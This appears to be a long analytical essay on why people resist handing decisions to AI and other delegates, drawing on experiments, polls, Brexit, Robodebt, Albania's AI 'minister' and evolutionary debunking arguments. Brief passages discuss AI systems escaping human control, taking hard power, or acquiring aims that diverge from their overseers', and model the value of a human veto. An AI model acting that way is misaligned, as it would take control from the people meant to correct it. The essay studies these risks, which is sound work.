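Hibbing and Alford (2004), in *Accepting Authoritative Decisions*, tested the underlying idea with experiments in which participants received a small payoff for different reasons. Sometimes a decision-maker had deliberately kept a large payoff for himself, and sometimes the same result came from chance or from what people had earned. Participants reacted much less favourably when the decision-maker had been selfish.

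Hibbing and Alford's result suggests that a player who receives $3 of a $20 pot would mind far more if another player chose that split than if a random draw produced it, because the other player took advantage of her. She has equally little control in both cases and receives the same amount, so if she objected to losing control, she should be equally unhappy with both. Hibbing and Alford describe humans as "wary cooperators", who will go along with a group and its decision-makers but are alert to anyone who exploits them.

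The same aversion seems to apply to leaders. In *Evolutionary theory and political leadership*, Smith, Larimer and colleagues (2007) report that people typically accept the need for leaders but strongly dislike those they believe are ambitious or greedy. Some people are much more sensitive to these traits than others. The finding is close to Boehm's account of foragers, and Smith and colleagues also look to evolution to explain it. If they are right, humans may well have an innate political aversion, specifically to leaders who use their position for themselves.

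However, Smith (2006), in *Representational Altruism*, discusses evidence that people who decide on behalf of others are sometimes predisposed to benefit those others at their own expense. An AI system has an advantage over human officials only to the extent that citizens doubt officials will act this way.

An experiment on taxes suggests that people who pay for political influence may want it mainly for what it can get them. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how he and his colleagues had participants earn money through a tedious task and pay 30 per cent of it in tax. By default, a random draw chose which of ten charities and other organisations received the tax, but participants could give up some of their income to vote on the recipient instead. The researchers compared three voting rules that differed in how much influence they gave each voter.

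People paid more for rules that gave them more influence, and they evaded less tax under those rules. Engel concludes that they sought influence as a means to the outcome they wanted. When asked, most correctly expected others to choose recipients that they themselves found acceptable, so a vote was a good way to keep the money away from organisations they disliked.

His interpretation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out that people value control for its own sake. A participant who expected others to vote as she would could have accepted a rule that gave her little influence, yet people paid more as their own influence grew. They may have wanted protection in case others voted differently than expected, or they may have liked having a say.

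### A neutral machine or a company's machine

If Hibbing and Alford are right, people's reaction to an AI system should depend on whom they think it serves. An AI system has no salary, no re-election campaign and no relatives to favour. People who see it as neutral should react to an unfavourable decision from it much as they would to an unlucky draw or a low test score. They might even prefer it to a politician who makes the same decision, because they would not suspect it of profiting.

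The prediction reverses if she sees the system as a company's property. The company wanted the contract, earns money from it and might gain from particular decisions, for example if the government pays it for every benefit claim the system rejects. Her reaction should then resemble the reaction to the player who kept most of the pot. A newspaper article about the company's profits might be enough to make the public see a system they had considered neutral as self-serving, even if its decisions stayed the same.

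A simple aversion to losing control predicts no such difference, because the citizen has equally little say whoever owns the system. Researchers could test this by describing the same AI system, with the same record of decisions, and telling some people that a public institute runs it and others that a company does. If people are equally opposed to both, that would support an aversion to losing control, or at least to machines. If they mainly oppose the company's system, that would support the wary-cooperator account.

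Wuttke and colleagues unintentionally came close to making this comparison. Their assessability warning is the only one that mentions a company with its own interests, which the developer protects by keeping its methods secret. If the wary-cooperator account is right, this warning should have had the largest effect. Perceived loss of control was 5.43 under both this warning and the dependency warning. Trust fell by 0.55 points under the assessability warning and 0.51 under the dependency warning, a difference too small to mean much. These results count slightly against the account, but the three warnings differ in many other ways, and the developer described does not profit from the decisions themselves.

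Another study by Raviv fits the account better. According to Columbia University, this multinational research found broad support for AI regulation that is inclusive, enforceable and neutrally administered. People who want a neutral regulator are still leaving the decisions to somebody else. They seem to want protection from interested parties more than a personal say, although few people would tell a researcher that they preferred a biased regulator.

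### Control as one worry among several

General opinion polls give a rough idea of how much people worry about losing control compared with other things. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, a July 2026 post from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that 42 per cent of US voters think AI will be more helpful in the future and 39 per cent think it will be more harmful. About four in ten feel worried about AI, a smaller share than three years earlier.

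The post's headline is about control, but when voters were asked which worried them more, AI disrupting the economy or AI escaping human control, they leaned towards the economy. Their biggest concern overall was whether they could trust and rely on AI models, followed by job losses. The post doesn't give the exact wording of the question or the size of the difference. The wording matters because "AI falling out of human control" suggests a machine that nobody can stop, while a government AI system could leave citizens with very little say even if a ministry fully controlled it.

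The post argues that economic worries are also about control, because workers want to know who will benefit from their work. In focus groups, young Americans feared that AI was shifting power from workers to employers. But a person can fear unemployment because she needs the wages. If every material worry counts as a worry about control, no poll could show that people care more about something else.

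Economic fears can also affect how people see their government. LMU (2026), Wuttke's university in Munich, describes a study that began with survey data from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. Most respondents believed that AI displaces more human work than it creates. The researchers report that holding this belief more strongly causes people to be less satisfied with democracy and to take less part in political debates about future technology.

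The study offers a rival explanation for political discontent about AI, which is that people are unhappy because they expect AI to take their jobs, regardless of who makes public decisions. The discontented people also withdrew from debate, which is closer to the passivity of Seligman and Maier's dogs than to a revolt. But people who withdraw have not necessarily accepted AI, and they may later vote for a party that promises to ban it.

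Attitudes to AI also depend on the role people are asked to imagine. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) examined how willing 30,994 people in 35 countries were to let AI act as a companion, a mental health adviser, a doctor or a teacher of children. People were most willing to accept it as a companion. This is consistent with people guarding their control, since a companion has no authority over anyone, but also with worry about mistakes, since a bad companion does less damage than a bad doctor. None of the four roles involves public authority, and a person who would refuse an AI doctor might still accept an AI that checks tax returns.

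### Those who would give up the decisions

An aversion to losing control should show up more clearly in the officials whose decisions an AI system takes over than in citizens, so citizens are in some ways the wrong people to ask about it.

Self-interest makes officials' attitudes to AI harder to interpret, because it can lead them to oppose or support a system whether or not they care about control for its own sake. Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues (2026) study it in *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats’ Preferences for the use of AI*. An official may oppose an AI system because it threatens her job, budget or standing in the office, or support one because it takes over dull work or gives her something else to blame for unpopular decisions.

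Comparing officials with citizens would therefore reveal little about whether officials resent losing control. Officials who opposed an AI system more than citizens did might be protecting their jobs, or they might know from experience how often the rules fail to fit a case. A better survey would guarantee the officials' jobs and pay, then ask about two equally good systems, one that decides their own cases and one that decides similar cases in another department. Officials who trusted the second system but rejected the first would be either attached to their own decisions or overconfident in them. Researchers could check for overconfidence by asking officials to predict how their own decisions would compare with the system's.

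Business leaders are comparable to a limited extent, since they also have authority to lose. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that 86 per cent of the owners and executives surveyed agreed that full ownership and control of the AI systems, data and models they use should be a priority. They had commercial reasons to want this, as 56 per cent were concerned that competitors would benefit from AI models trained on their company's data. They also did not have to give anything up to agree with the statement.

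### A common fear need not be an innate one

Polls can show that many people fear losing control to AI, but not where the fear comes from. Suppose 70 per cent of a country's adults agree that AI in government would take away their control. An innate need for control would explain that answer, but so would reactance, loss aversion, a habit of relying on human officials, a dislike of being at the mercy of whoever runs the system, or having read about a government algorithm that wrongly accused people of fraud.

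How common a fear is doesn't show whether it is innate either. A poll might find that most people fear snakes and that most fear nuclear power stations, but natural selection could have prepared humans to fear only the snakes.

The questions may also measure something broader than a reaction to AI. In the British experiment, people who had read only about human officials already scored slightly above the middle of the scale for perceived loss of control. Many of them evidently felt that anonymous forces ran their lives. Someone angry about immigration, the banks or the last election could agree with the same statements. The increase after reading about AI, a third of a point, is small compared with this general discontent.

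Changes in opinion also don't show whether resistance to AI is innate or learned. If worry about AI falls over several years, as it has in the United States, people may have learned that their earlier fears were exaggerated, but an innate fear can also subside when its trigger comes to seem less dangerous. The workers who changed their minds after reading expert commentary show that beliefs affect support for AI in government, which could be true whether the resistance is innate or learned.

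Survey experiments can reveal more than polls because researchers can vary the delegate, its owner and the right to appeal one at a time. Researchers could also ask people directly about anger and whether they would still object if the system's decisions were better for them personally.

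## Political disputes over delegated decisions

Real disputes show which losses of control people mind enough to act on, because marching, suing or changing a vote takes more effort than objecting to an AI system in a survey. But these disputes also involve lost income, party rivalry and mistakes. Four questions help to separate the causes: who lost which power, what grounds the opponents gave, whether errors or material losses alone could explain the opposition, and what ended it.

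### Interest rates

The British chancellor, who runs the finance ministry, used to set interest rates. In May 1997, days after Labour won an election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, handed that decision to the Bank of England. He gave up one of his main powers, and voters lost a little of their collective control because they could no longer vote out the person who set the rates.

Economists had argued that governments would do better without this power. In a simple version of a model that Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983, a government's loss is

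L = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation that firms and workers expected, and b is how much the government values the brief boom that surprise inflation brings. Once people have formed their expectations, the government does best by choosing π = b. If b is 4, it chooses 4 per cent. But firms see this coming and expect 4 per cent, so there is no surprise, no boom and a loss of 8. If a central bank that ignored booms set the rates instead, it would choose zero inflation, people would expect zero, and the loss would be zero. In this model, control over interest rates has a negative instrumental value for the government.

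The Conservatives at first opposed letting the Bank of England set interest rates but accepted it in 2000, and no mass movement formed to reverse it. The change may have been easier to accept because the government still sets the inflation target and Parliament can take the power back by passing a law. Few voters had thought of interest rates as theirs to decide, and many may not have noticed the change, so the lack of protest is weak evidence that they would accept a loss of control they did notice.

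Politicians have sometimes been less willing to accept delegated decisions. In 2025 President Trump repeatedly demanded that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut interest rates, and he tried to dismiss one of its governors. But cheap credit is popular, so a president can want lower rates without valuing control for its own sake.

### "Take back control"

Britain also delegated power to the European Union, though as a member it had votes within the EU. Parliament alone could not block many EU rules, and the government could not freely limit immigration from other member states. According to LSE's *Taking back control post Brexit isn't about redesigning the democratic system* (2017), Leave campaigners argued that Britain had repeatedly given away control in the hope of influence, and that the loss was real but the influence was "a mirage". This argument is partly about results, since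 it implies that real influence might have justified the loss.

The Leave campaign's slogan was "Take Back Control". In *Brexit Behaviourally*, Fras surveyed more than 450 Leave voters, who found it four times as effective as "Take Control". The word "back" implies that voters used to have control, which should make the slogan stronger if people are loss-averse or prone to reactance. But these voters had heard the slogan throughout the campaign and had voted for the side that used it. A survey of people who had never heard either version would be a better test.

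The best-known evidence that a felt loss of control predicted the Brexit vote comes from the British Election Study's *Brexit Britain* (2016). The study asked people how far they agreed that they often had little influence over what happened to them, and that they could make their plans work. These questions measure what psychologists call locus of control. People who felt that outside forces controlled their lives were much more likely to vote Leave.

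The researchers related the vote to locus of control without adjusting for anything else. Leave voters also tended to be older and poorer and were less likely to have a degree, and poorer people may well feel less in control. Birmingham City University's *Brexit and mental wellbeing* reports no difference in locus of control between Leave voters, Remain voters and people who did not vote. Other attitudes in the British Election Study differed a great deal between the two sides. Nearly 80 per cent of those who strongly agreed that things in Britain used to be better voted Leave, compared with fewer than 15 per cent of those who strongly disagreed.

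The two questions also measure how much control people feel they have, not whether they have lost any. Someone who has always felt powerless can get the same score as someone who began to feel that way after losing a business last year. EU membership also had little effect on whether most people's plans worked out. If locus of control did affect the vote, some people may have used their vote to express a frustration that began in their own lives. Experiments on personal control would then be relevant to politics, but only loosely, because the institution that voters punished may not be the one that reduced their control.

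Immigration offers a simpler explanation of the Brexit vote. Goodwin and Milazzo note in *Taking Back Control* that research points to it as a key driver, and the British Election Study found that it was Leave voters' main concern before the official campaign. People who want fewer immigrants want control of the border as a means to that end. But the explanations overlap. In *What psychology reveals about the Brexit vote*, Proudfoot describes research linking people's views on immigration to their general sense of control over their lives. If feeling powerless makes people fear immigration, a study that adjusts for views on immigration will understate the effect of powerlessness on the vote. Political alienation is another possible explanation. Fox notes in *Political alienation and referendums* that journalists have often linked support for Brexit to anger at the political and economic system.

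We also can't treat the vote as a control premium, with Leave voters knowingly giving up income to govern themselves. The Treasury had estimated that leaving would cost £4,300 per household per year, while the Leave campaign claimed that membership cost £350 million a week. Most of the Leave voters in Fras's survey thought the Treasury's figure was the smaller sum. Across about 27 million households, it comes to some £116 billion a year, roughly six times the £18 billion a year implied by the campaign's figure. Because most of these voters misjudged the sums so badly, their votes don't show how much income they would give up for control.

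Britain left the EU in January 2020. Powers returned to ministers and Parliament, while the individual voter remained one among tens of millions.

### Grades and debts

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic. Teachers proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then used a statistical model to set most of the final grades. For a large class, the model estimated how many of each grade to award from the school's recent results, adjusted for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades in the order of the teacher's ranking. If a class was due two A grades, the student ranked third could get no higher than a B, however good her work was.

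Eighteen-year-olds received their A-level results on 13 August. Almost 40 per cent of the grades were lower than the teachers had proposed, and some students lost university places. Students protested in the streets, and on 17 August the government agreed to give each student the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

These students had lost control in the strict sense. In an exam, a student affects her grade through her own work, whereas the model limited grades based on earlier pupils' results. The students also had a strong complaint about unfairness, because very small classes, which are more common in private schools, kept their teachers' grades. The settlement raised many of the grades, but it gave control to teachers rather than students. A student who got the same grade from the model and her teacher had lost as much control as one whom the model marked down. A survey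 comparing how angry these two groups were could have shown whether the control or the grade mattered more.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did more damage, and its victims waited much longer for a remedy. From 2016 the welfare agency used an automated system to look for people who had claimed too much. If someone did not supply details of her earnings, the system spread her annual income from tax records evenly over the year. For example, someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits and earned nothing for the other half, had a total income of A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appeared to have hidden A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits. She then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

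Claimants lost a protection because the agency no longer established that they owed a debt before demanding repayment. They objected mainly that they did not owe the money, and people can make that objection without an innate aversion to losing control. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

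The students won in four days and the benefit claimants in about three years. All the students got their results on the same morning, and parents, schools and newspapers supported them. The claimants received their letters separately and had fewer powerful allies. So the speed of a victory is better evidence of how well people can organise than of how much they resent a decision.

### Albania's AI minister

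The protests against the exam model and Robodebt began after those systems had harmed people, whereas politicians in Albania opposed an AI system that had apparently not made any decisions yet.

AP's *Albania's leader says his new anti-corruption 'minister' is an AI* (2025) reported that Prime Minister Edi Rama's new cabinet would include Diella, an AI "minister" in charge of public tenders. Rama promised the tenders would become "100% free of corruption". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the state's online services. According to Firstpost, Rama said the awarding of contracts would pass from ministries to the AI platform step by step. The ministries therefore stood to lose power over others, while ordinary citizens had no decision right to lose because they had never awarded the contracts.

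Rama later played down the transfer. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, which relays a report by El País, quotes him as saying that Diella would process data quickly and would not govern or take final decisions. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or enabled a fraud. Jorida Tabaku, an MP for the opposition Democratic Party, warned that the AI could become a black box that concentrates power instead of exposing abuses.

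Tabaku's warning does not depend on Diella making errors. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the president's decrees made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running Diella. If the ministries had really lost control of tenders, the prime minister might have gained influence over those tenders, whatever the software did. A citizen who dislikes being at the mercy of powerful people would then have reason to object, even if she had no feelings about machines.

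Thirty-nine Democratic Party MPs asked the Constitutional Court to annul the decrees, arguing that the government had created a new ministerial structure with powers that had no basis in the constitution or the law. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. Its grounds were largely procedural, including that the MPs lacked standing to bring a dispute between branches of the state.

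The court published its full reasons in November. Radio Nacional reports that the judges described Diella as a data-processing tool with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers, in the court's view, and responsibility stays with the official to whom the law gives the power. With this reasoning, the majority in effect answered the fear that a machine had taken power. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

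By then a corruption scandal had drawn attention from the constitutional argument. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) notes the irony. According to Digi24, Albanians' scepticism about the AI turned to outrage when prosecutors placed the head of the agency and her deputy under house arrest, so the greatest anger followed allegations against officials rather than against the AI.

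DW quotes the IT expert Besmir Semanaj, who sees no public evidence that Diella has begun making decisions autonomously. Errors by the system therefore can't explain the opposition to it, and nobody can say how Albanians would have reacted to an AI that really awarded contracts. Party rivalry might explain the opposition, since the Democrats would probably have attacked any project on which Rama had staked his reputation.

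### Keeping people in charge of weapons

Governments have also promised not to give AI certain decisions. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control that decision. Under these commitments, the leaders who could order a nuclear strike kept that power, and citizens gained no additional say.

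The danger of error is reason enough for such a commitment. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Suppose an automated system launched by mistake on one alert in 10,000 and received ten alerts a year. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be

1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 0.05

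or about 5 per cent. A person who did not care at all who made the decision could find that risk unacceptable.

Leaders sometimes accept automation, as Soviet leaders did to protect their ability to strike back. Their partly automatic system, Perimeter, was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed them.

A newer dispute concerns who may restrict the military use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their own companies to resist similar pressure. They could argue that people must keep the decision to kill. A defence official could answer that an elected government,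 not a private company, must control how the country defends itself. Both would be objecting to a loss of human control, but the employees would mean control over machines and the official would mean public control over a company.

### The dispute over the pace of AI

The 2026 dispute over how fast AI should develop has the same ambiguity. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the statement asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing development, should that become necessary. The signatories included senior executives. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a list copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

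The statement, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, concerns AI systems that help build their successors. It warns that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories say that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is why they did not simply ask their employers to do so.

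Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are two companies, and each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company fully controls its own speed but not the industry's, and it does better by racing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer to slow down together.

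The signatories were therefore asking for a way to limit their own employers' freedom so that people could jointly control the result. Somebody who resented every loss of control would not want that. But most of the signatories probably do not decide how fast their companies move, so they would lose less control under a limit than a chief executive would.

President Trump took a different position, though not immediately. A day after the statement came out, he said his administration was "looking at controls" but did not want to fall behind China, according to Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls*. On 14 September he wrote that the only control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Scribner's (2026) *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. His stated reasons, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays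 need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*, were that the federal government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that further restrictions could make the country lose its lead over China.

Trump rejected new rules and claimed that the president was in control. His critics wanted to put that control elsewhere. According to EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail*, Barack Obama called for laws and regulations, and Kamala Harris called for a federal oversight body and an international agreement that includes China. The New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to coordinate their pace themselves.

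Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that more than 60 of Trump's allies had also asked for stricter control, writing to him in May in favour of mandatory testing and government approval of dangerous AI systems before release. They objected to "unelected elites" who experiment on the public without accountability. They were complaining about the people who run AI companies, whereas the employees had warned in their statement about the AI systems.

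All of them could sincerely say that they were defending human control. They differed over whether it was most dangerous to lose control to AI systems, to the companies that build them, to China or to officials in Washington. Even if every human were born with an equally strong aversion to losing control, we could not predict from this whether a particular person would support a slowdown. We would need to know whom she distrusts, and how likely she thinks it is that AI systems will escape control or that China will win the race.

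### Losing a say and losing a position

When a decision is delegated, citizens usually lose some of the influence they shared over it. An office-holder may lose the power to make the decision, along with the staff, status, budget and favours that go with it. The table lists these losses separately.

| Case | Citizens | Office-holders |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank independence | Could no longer vote out whoever set interest rates | The chancellor lost the power to set them |
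| EU membership | Shared control over some laws with voters in other countries | MPs and ministers lost some national powers, but ministers gained votes on EU law |
| Exam grades | Students lost the chance to earn a grade in an exam | Teachers lost the final say on many of the grades they had proposed |
| Robodebt | Claimants lost a protection against false debts | Officials lost checking work, but ministers kept control of the policy |
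| Diella | Lost no decision they had held, but feared having nobody to blame | Ministries stood to lose the award of contracts |
| Nuclear commitments | Lost nothing | Leaders kept their power |

In most of these cases, the people who chose to delegate did not lose the most. Australian ministers did not receive the Robodebt letters, and Rama did not propose to automate the office of prime minister. Gordon Brown gave up a power of his own, but gained an institution to blame for unpopular interest rates. An office-holder's willingness to automate decisions about other people is therefore not evidence that she would accept the same treatment.

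Office-holders can also resist without any visible political dispute. A procurement official who dislikes an AI system can delay sending it data, or classify a contract as too unusual for it. If she objects in public, she will probably talk about errors and accountability, because few voters would sympathise with her over lost influence. Her warnings may still be correct. In the pace dispute, new legislation would bind the president as well as the companies. Trump therefore had an office-holder's reason to oppose it, but his concern about China would also lead him to oppose it.

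### Delegation without protest

Disputes make news, so a list of disputes overstates how much people resist. Every day, millions of drivers let a navigation app choose their route, and many viewers let a recommendation system suggest what to watch. Neither practice has led to anything like the exam protests. Netflix executives Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt wrote in a 2015 paper that recommendations influenced about 80 per cent of the hours people streamed.

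Drivers who use a navigation app give up very little control. They choose to use it, pick the destination and can ignore any instruction, and if the app is wrong, they arrive a few minutes late. A navigation system that locked the steering wheel, or one that the government made compulsory, would be a closer comparison with automated welfare decisions.

Navigation apps have met opposition from people who did not choose them. In 2018 the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed dozens of side streets to outsiders at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through them. The drivers had delegated their choice of route to the apps. Residents could object to the resulting noise and congestion without caring that an algorithm had caused them.

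The lack of protest against recommendation systems is harder to interpret, because viewers don't see what the system left out. People sometimes object when the change is visible. In 2022 Instagram added more recommended posts from strangers to users' feeds, then reduced the number after many complaints. Users were used to seeing their friends' photos and had lost something they thought was theirs, so reactance is a plausible explanation, but they may just have found the recommended posts dull.

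### What a dispute can reveal about motive

People choose their public arguments to suit an audience. The Albanian MPs spoke of constitutional powers because a court can only rule on law, and the benefit claimants in Australia went to court over unlawful debts. We cannot infer from these arguments whether either group would also have resented a lawful and accurate system. Private messages or interviews would help, but people may not know their own motives, and many would rather remember acting on principle than out of anger.

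Researchers know most about the automated systems that went wrong, because systems that work well seldom attract a public inquiry. People affected by Robodebt and the exam model lost control but also received false debts or lower grades, so their reactions cannot show how people would react to a loss of control alone.

Still, cases can disprove sweeping claims. People generally accept independent central banks, which shows that they do not always fight giving up an important public decision. The end of the exam protests shows that students may accept another person's decision in place of a machine's. The EU case complicates the idea that people come to accept a restriction once it is certain. In a 1975 referendum, two-thirds of British voters chose to stay in the European Community, which seemed to settle the matter, yet opposition returned and won 41 years later.

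The best evidence about motive would come from people who oppose a system even though they gain from it. A student who refused a higher grade because a model had awarded it, or a contractor who won more tenders under an AI system and still campaigned against it, would be giving something up because they cared who made the decision. A government could look for such people by introducing an accurate system in randomly chosen districts and comparing complaints from people whose results improved with complaints from similar people in other districts.

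## Whether an emotional origin discredits the resistance

Suppose a government ran that trial and found people who opposed an accurate AI system even though it had improved their own results. A minister might dismiss their opposition with the following argument:

1. People oppose handing decisions to AI because evolution gave them an aversion to losing control.
2. They feel this aversion whether or not the handover is a good idea.
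3. Their opposition is therefore no reason against the handover.

Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, says such arguments appeal to the evolutionary origins of beliefs about what is good or bad to undermine the justification for those beliefs.

Showing where a belief came from can discredit it. Suppose a man thinks his neighbour is a thief only because a hypnotist planted the idea, and the hypnotist would have planted it whether or not the neighbour stole anything. Once the man learns this, he has no reason to go on believing it, but the neighbour could still be a thief. Similarly, even if the minister's argument succeeded, it would remove one reason against the handover without showing that the handover was good.

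### Where the opposition comes from

The minister first needs evidence that an evolved aversion to losing control motivates these opponents. Some philosophers think debunking arguments succeed or fail largely regardless of such empirical details. Hopster (2018) disagrees in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, because the best-known versions include substantive claims about how moral judgements evolved. Babies and monkeys like having control, but nobody has shown that the same liking makes voters oppose AI in government, such as an automated tax office. If a voter learned her resistance over years in which deciding for herself worked well, it rests on evidence, though that evidence may be out of date.

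Many opponents also give arguments, which other people can check. The Australians who received false debt notices were no doubt angry, but they were right that they did not owe the money. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares moral beliefs with mathematical ones. Evolution helps explain why humans can do mathematics, but a full explanation of why a competent mathematician believes a theorem must include her reasons for thinking it true. If people sometimes hold moral beliefs because they have recognised good reasons for them, a purely evolutionary explanation of those beliefs is incomplete too.

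The economist Robin Hanson has made a charge like the minister's against people who worry about AI. He thinks hearing about powerful and alien AIs triggers people's general fear of difference, which leads them to "other" the AIs. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's reasoning. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill, overthrow governments or create a worthless future. Hanson thinks these expectations are false, so he attributes the extra fear to arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

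Hanson's case depends on whether the expectations are false. He argues that AIs will resemble humans because developers will design them to fill human roles, and that laws and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument, since laws that protect humans may not hold if AIs have most of the hard power. The fear is mistaken if Hanson is right about the facts and justified if he is wrong, whether or not it began as a crude reaction to strangers.

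### What the aversion might track

The minister also assumes that the aversion is unrelated to whether delegation is good. The best-known argument of this kind is in Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), which argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks or feels. Street argues that evolution has greatly influenced what humans value, and that realists have to explain how this influence relates to the independent truths they believe in.

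If there is no relation, our values could match the truth only by coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If there is a relation, realists have to say that our ancestors survived better because they recognised the truth about value. Street thinks a better explanation is that parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring for children is good in itself.

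Realists have replied in several ways. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the view that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. *Darwin and moral realism* considers a normative claim and argues that realists can answer Street whether the claim is true or false.

An aversion to losing control is easier to defend than moral realism, because it could be useful just by responding to danger, without detecting any independent moral truth. A forager whose food and safety depended on someone else's decisions was in trouble if that person turned against her. Fear of heights also has a plausible evolutionary origin, which makes the fear more credible, because falls killed some of our ancestors. The aversion to losing control might still be badly suited to AI. If it evolved in response to bullies and rivals, it could make people suspicious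 of a harmless system with a commanding tone but not of a dangerous one that is polite.

The argument has a further difficulty if realism is false. Suppose that what is good for a person depends on what she would value after careful reflection. If she learns where her aversion came from and still minds losing control, then losing control is bad for her, and she has missed no independent truth. Street herself thinks antirealist theories can accept that our values have nonrational causes. Kahane points out that debunking arguments presuppose objectivism, roughly the view that there are evaluative truths independent of our attitudes.

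Kahane argues that even if objectivism is true, people cannot use these arguments only against the values they dislike. Evolution also helped shape the beliefs that pain is bad and health is good. A minister who says the AI system makes better decisions relies on beliefs like these, so if she discredits every evolved value, she has no standard left for calling the system an improvement. If Henrich and Gil-White are right that humans evolved to defer to skilled people, she would also have to discount the opinions of citizens who welcome the system.

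She could reply that this particular aversion is unreliable. Some evidence supports this, since people in experiments have paid to keep control of decisions even when a delegate could not make them worse off. But an aversion that is often triggered when there is no threat can still be worth having as a warning.

### The smoke detector principle

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse explains needless anxiety by comparing it to a smoke detector's false alarms. A detector that never went off for burnt toast would probably miss some fires. If staying inside during a fire is 1,000 times as harmful as leaving the house, it is worth leaving whenever the chance of a fire is above 1 in 1,000. A family should therefore leave at every alarm, even if only one in 500 means a real fire.

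The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss developed a similar idea, error management theory. If one kind of mistake was repeatedly more harmful than another during human evolution, natural selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful one. They used the theory to explain why people misjudge whether others are sexually interested in them. The same reasoning could apply to control. A forager who refused to follow a good leader might have missed a few meals, while one who submitted to a bad leader could have died, so foragers would have done well to be too suspicious of leaders.

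This is a reason not to dismiss the aversion just because it is often wrong. However, nobody has measured how much these mistakes harmed our ancestors, and it is easy to make up a similar story for almost any bias. Too much suspicion may also no longer be the less harmful mistake, for example if refusing an AI doctor now causes more deaths than accepting one.

### When a veto is worth its cost

Whether a refusal is prudent depends on the risk. Imagine a tax office where officials can veto an AI system's decisions. Delegating fully, without a veto, would gain 4 units of value per period, because decisions would be faster and officials would no longer overrule good ones. But in each period there is a probability p that the system's aims diverge from the office's, which costs 1,000. Officials with a veto catch half of such cases. The net value of the veto per period is therefore

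½ × p × 1,000 − 4 = 500p − 4

| Probability of divergence | Loss the veto prevents | Gain the office gives up | Net value of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| 1% | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 4 | −1.5 |

If p is 1 per cent, an official who insists on the veto is prudent. If p is 0.5 per cent and she knows it, her insistence reflects a control premium of 1.5. An observer would see the same refusal in both cases, and perhaps the same anger. Nobody can yet estimate such a probability to within half a percentage point, so we often can't tell the cases apart.

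The result also depends on how good the officials are at spotting trouble. If they catch one case in ten instead of half, the veto is worth keeping only if p is above 4 per cent. People who changed a model's bicycle forecasts mostly made them worse, so we should not assume a human check works well.

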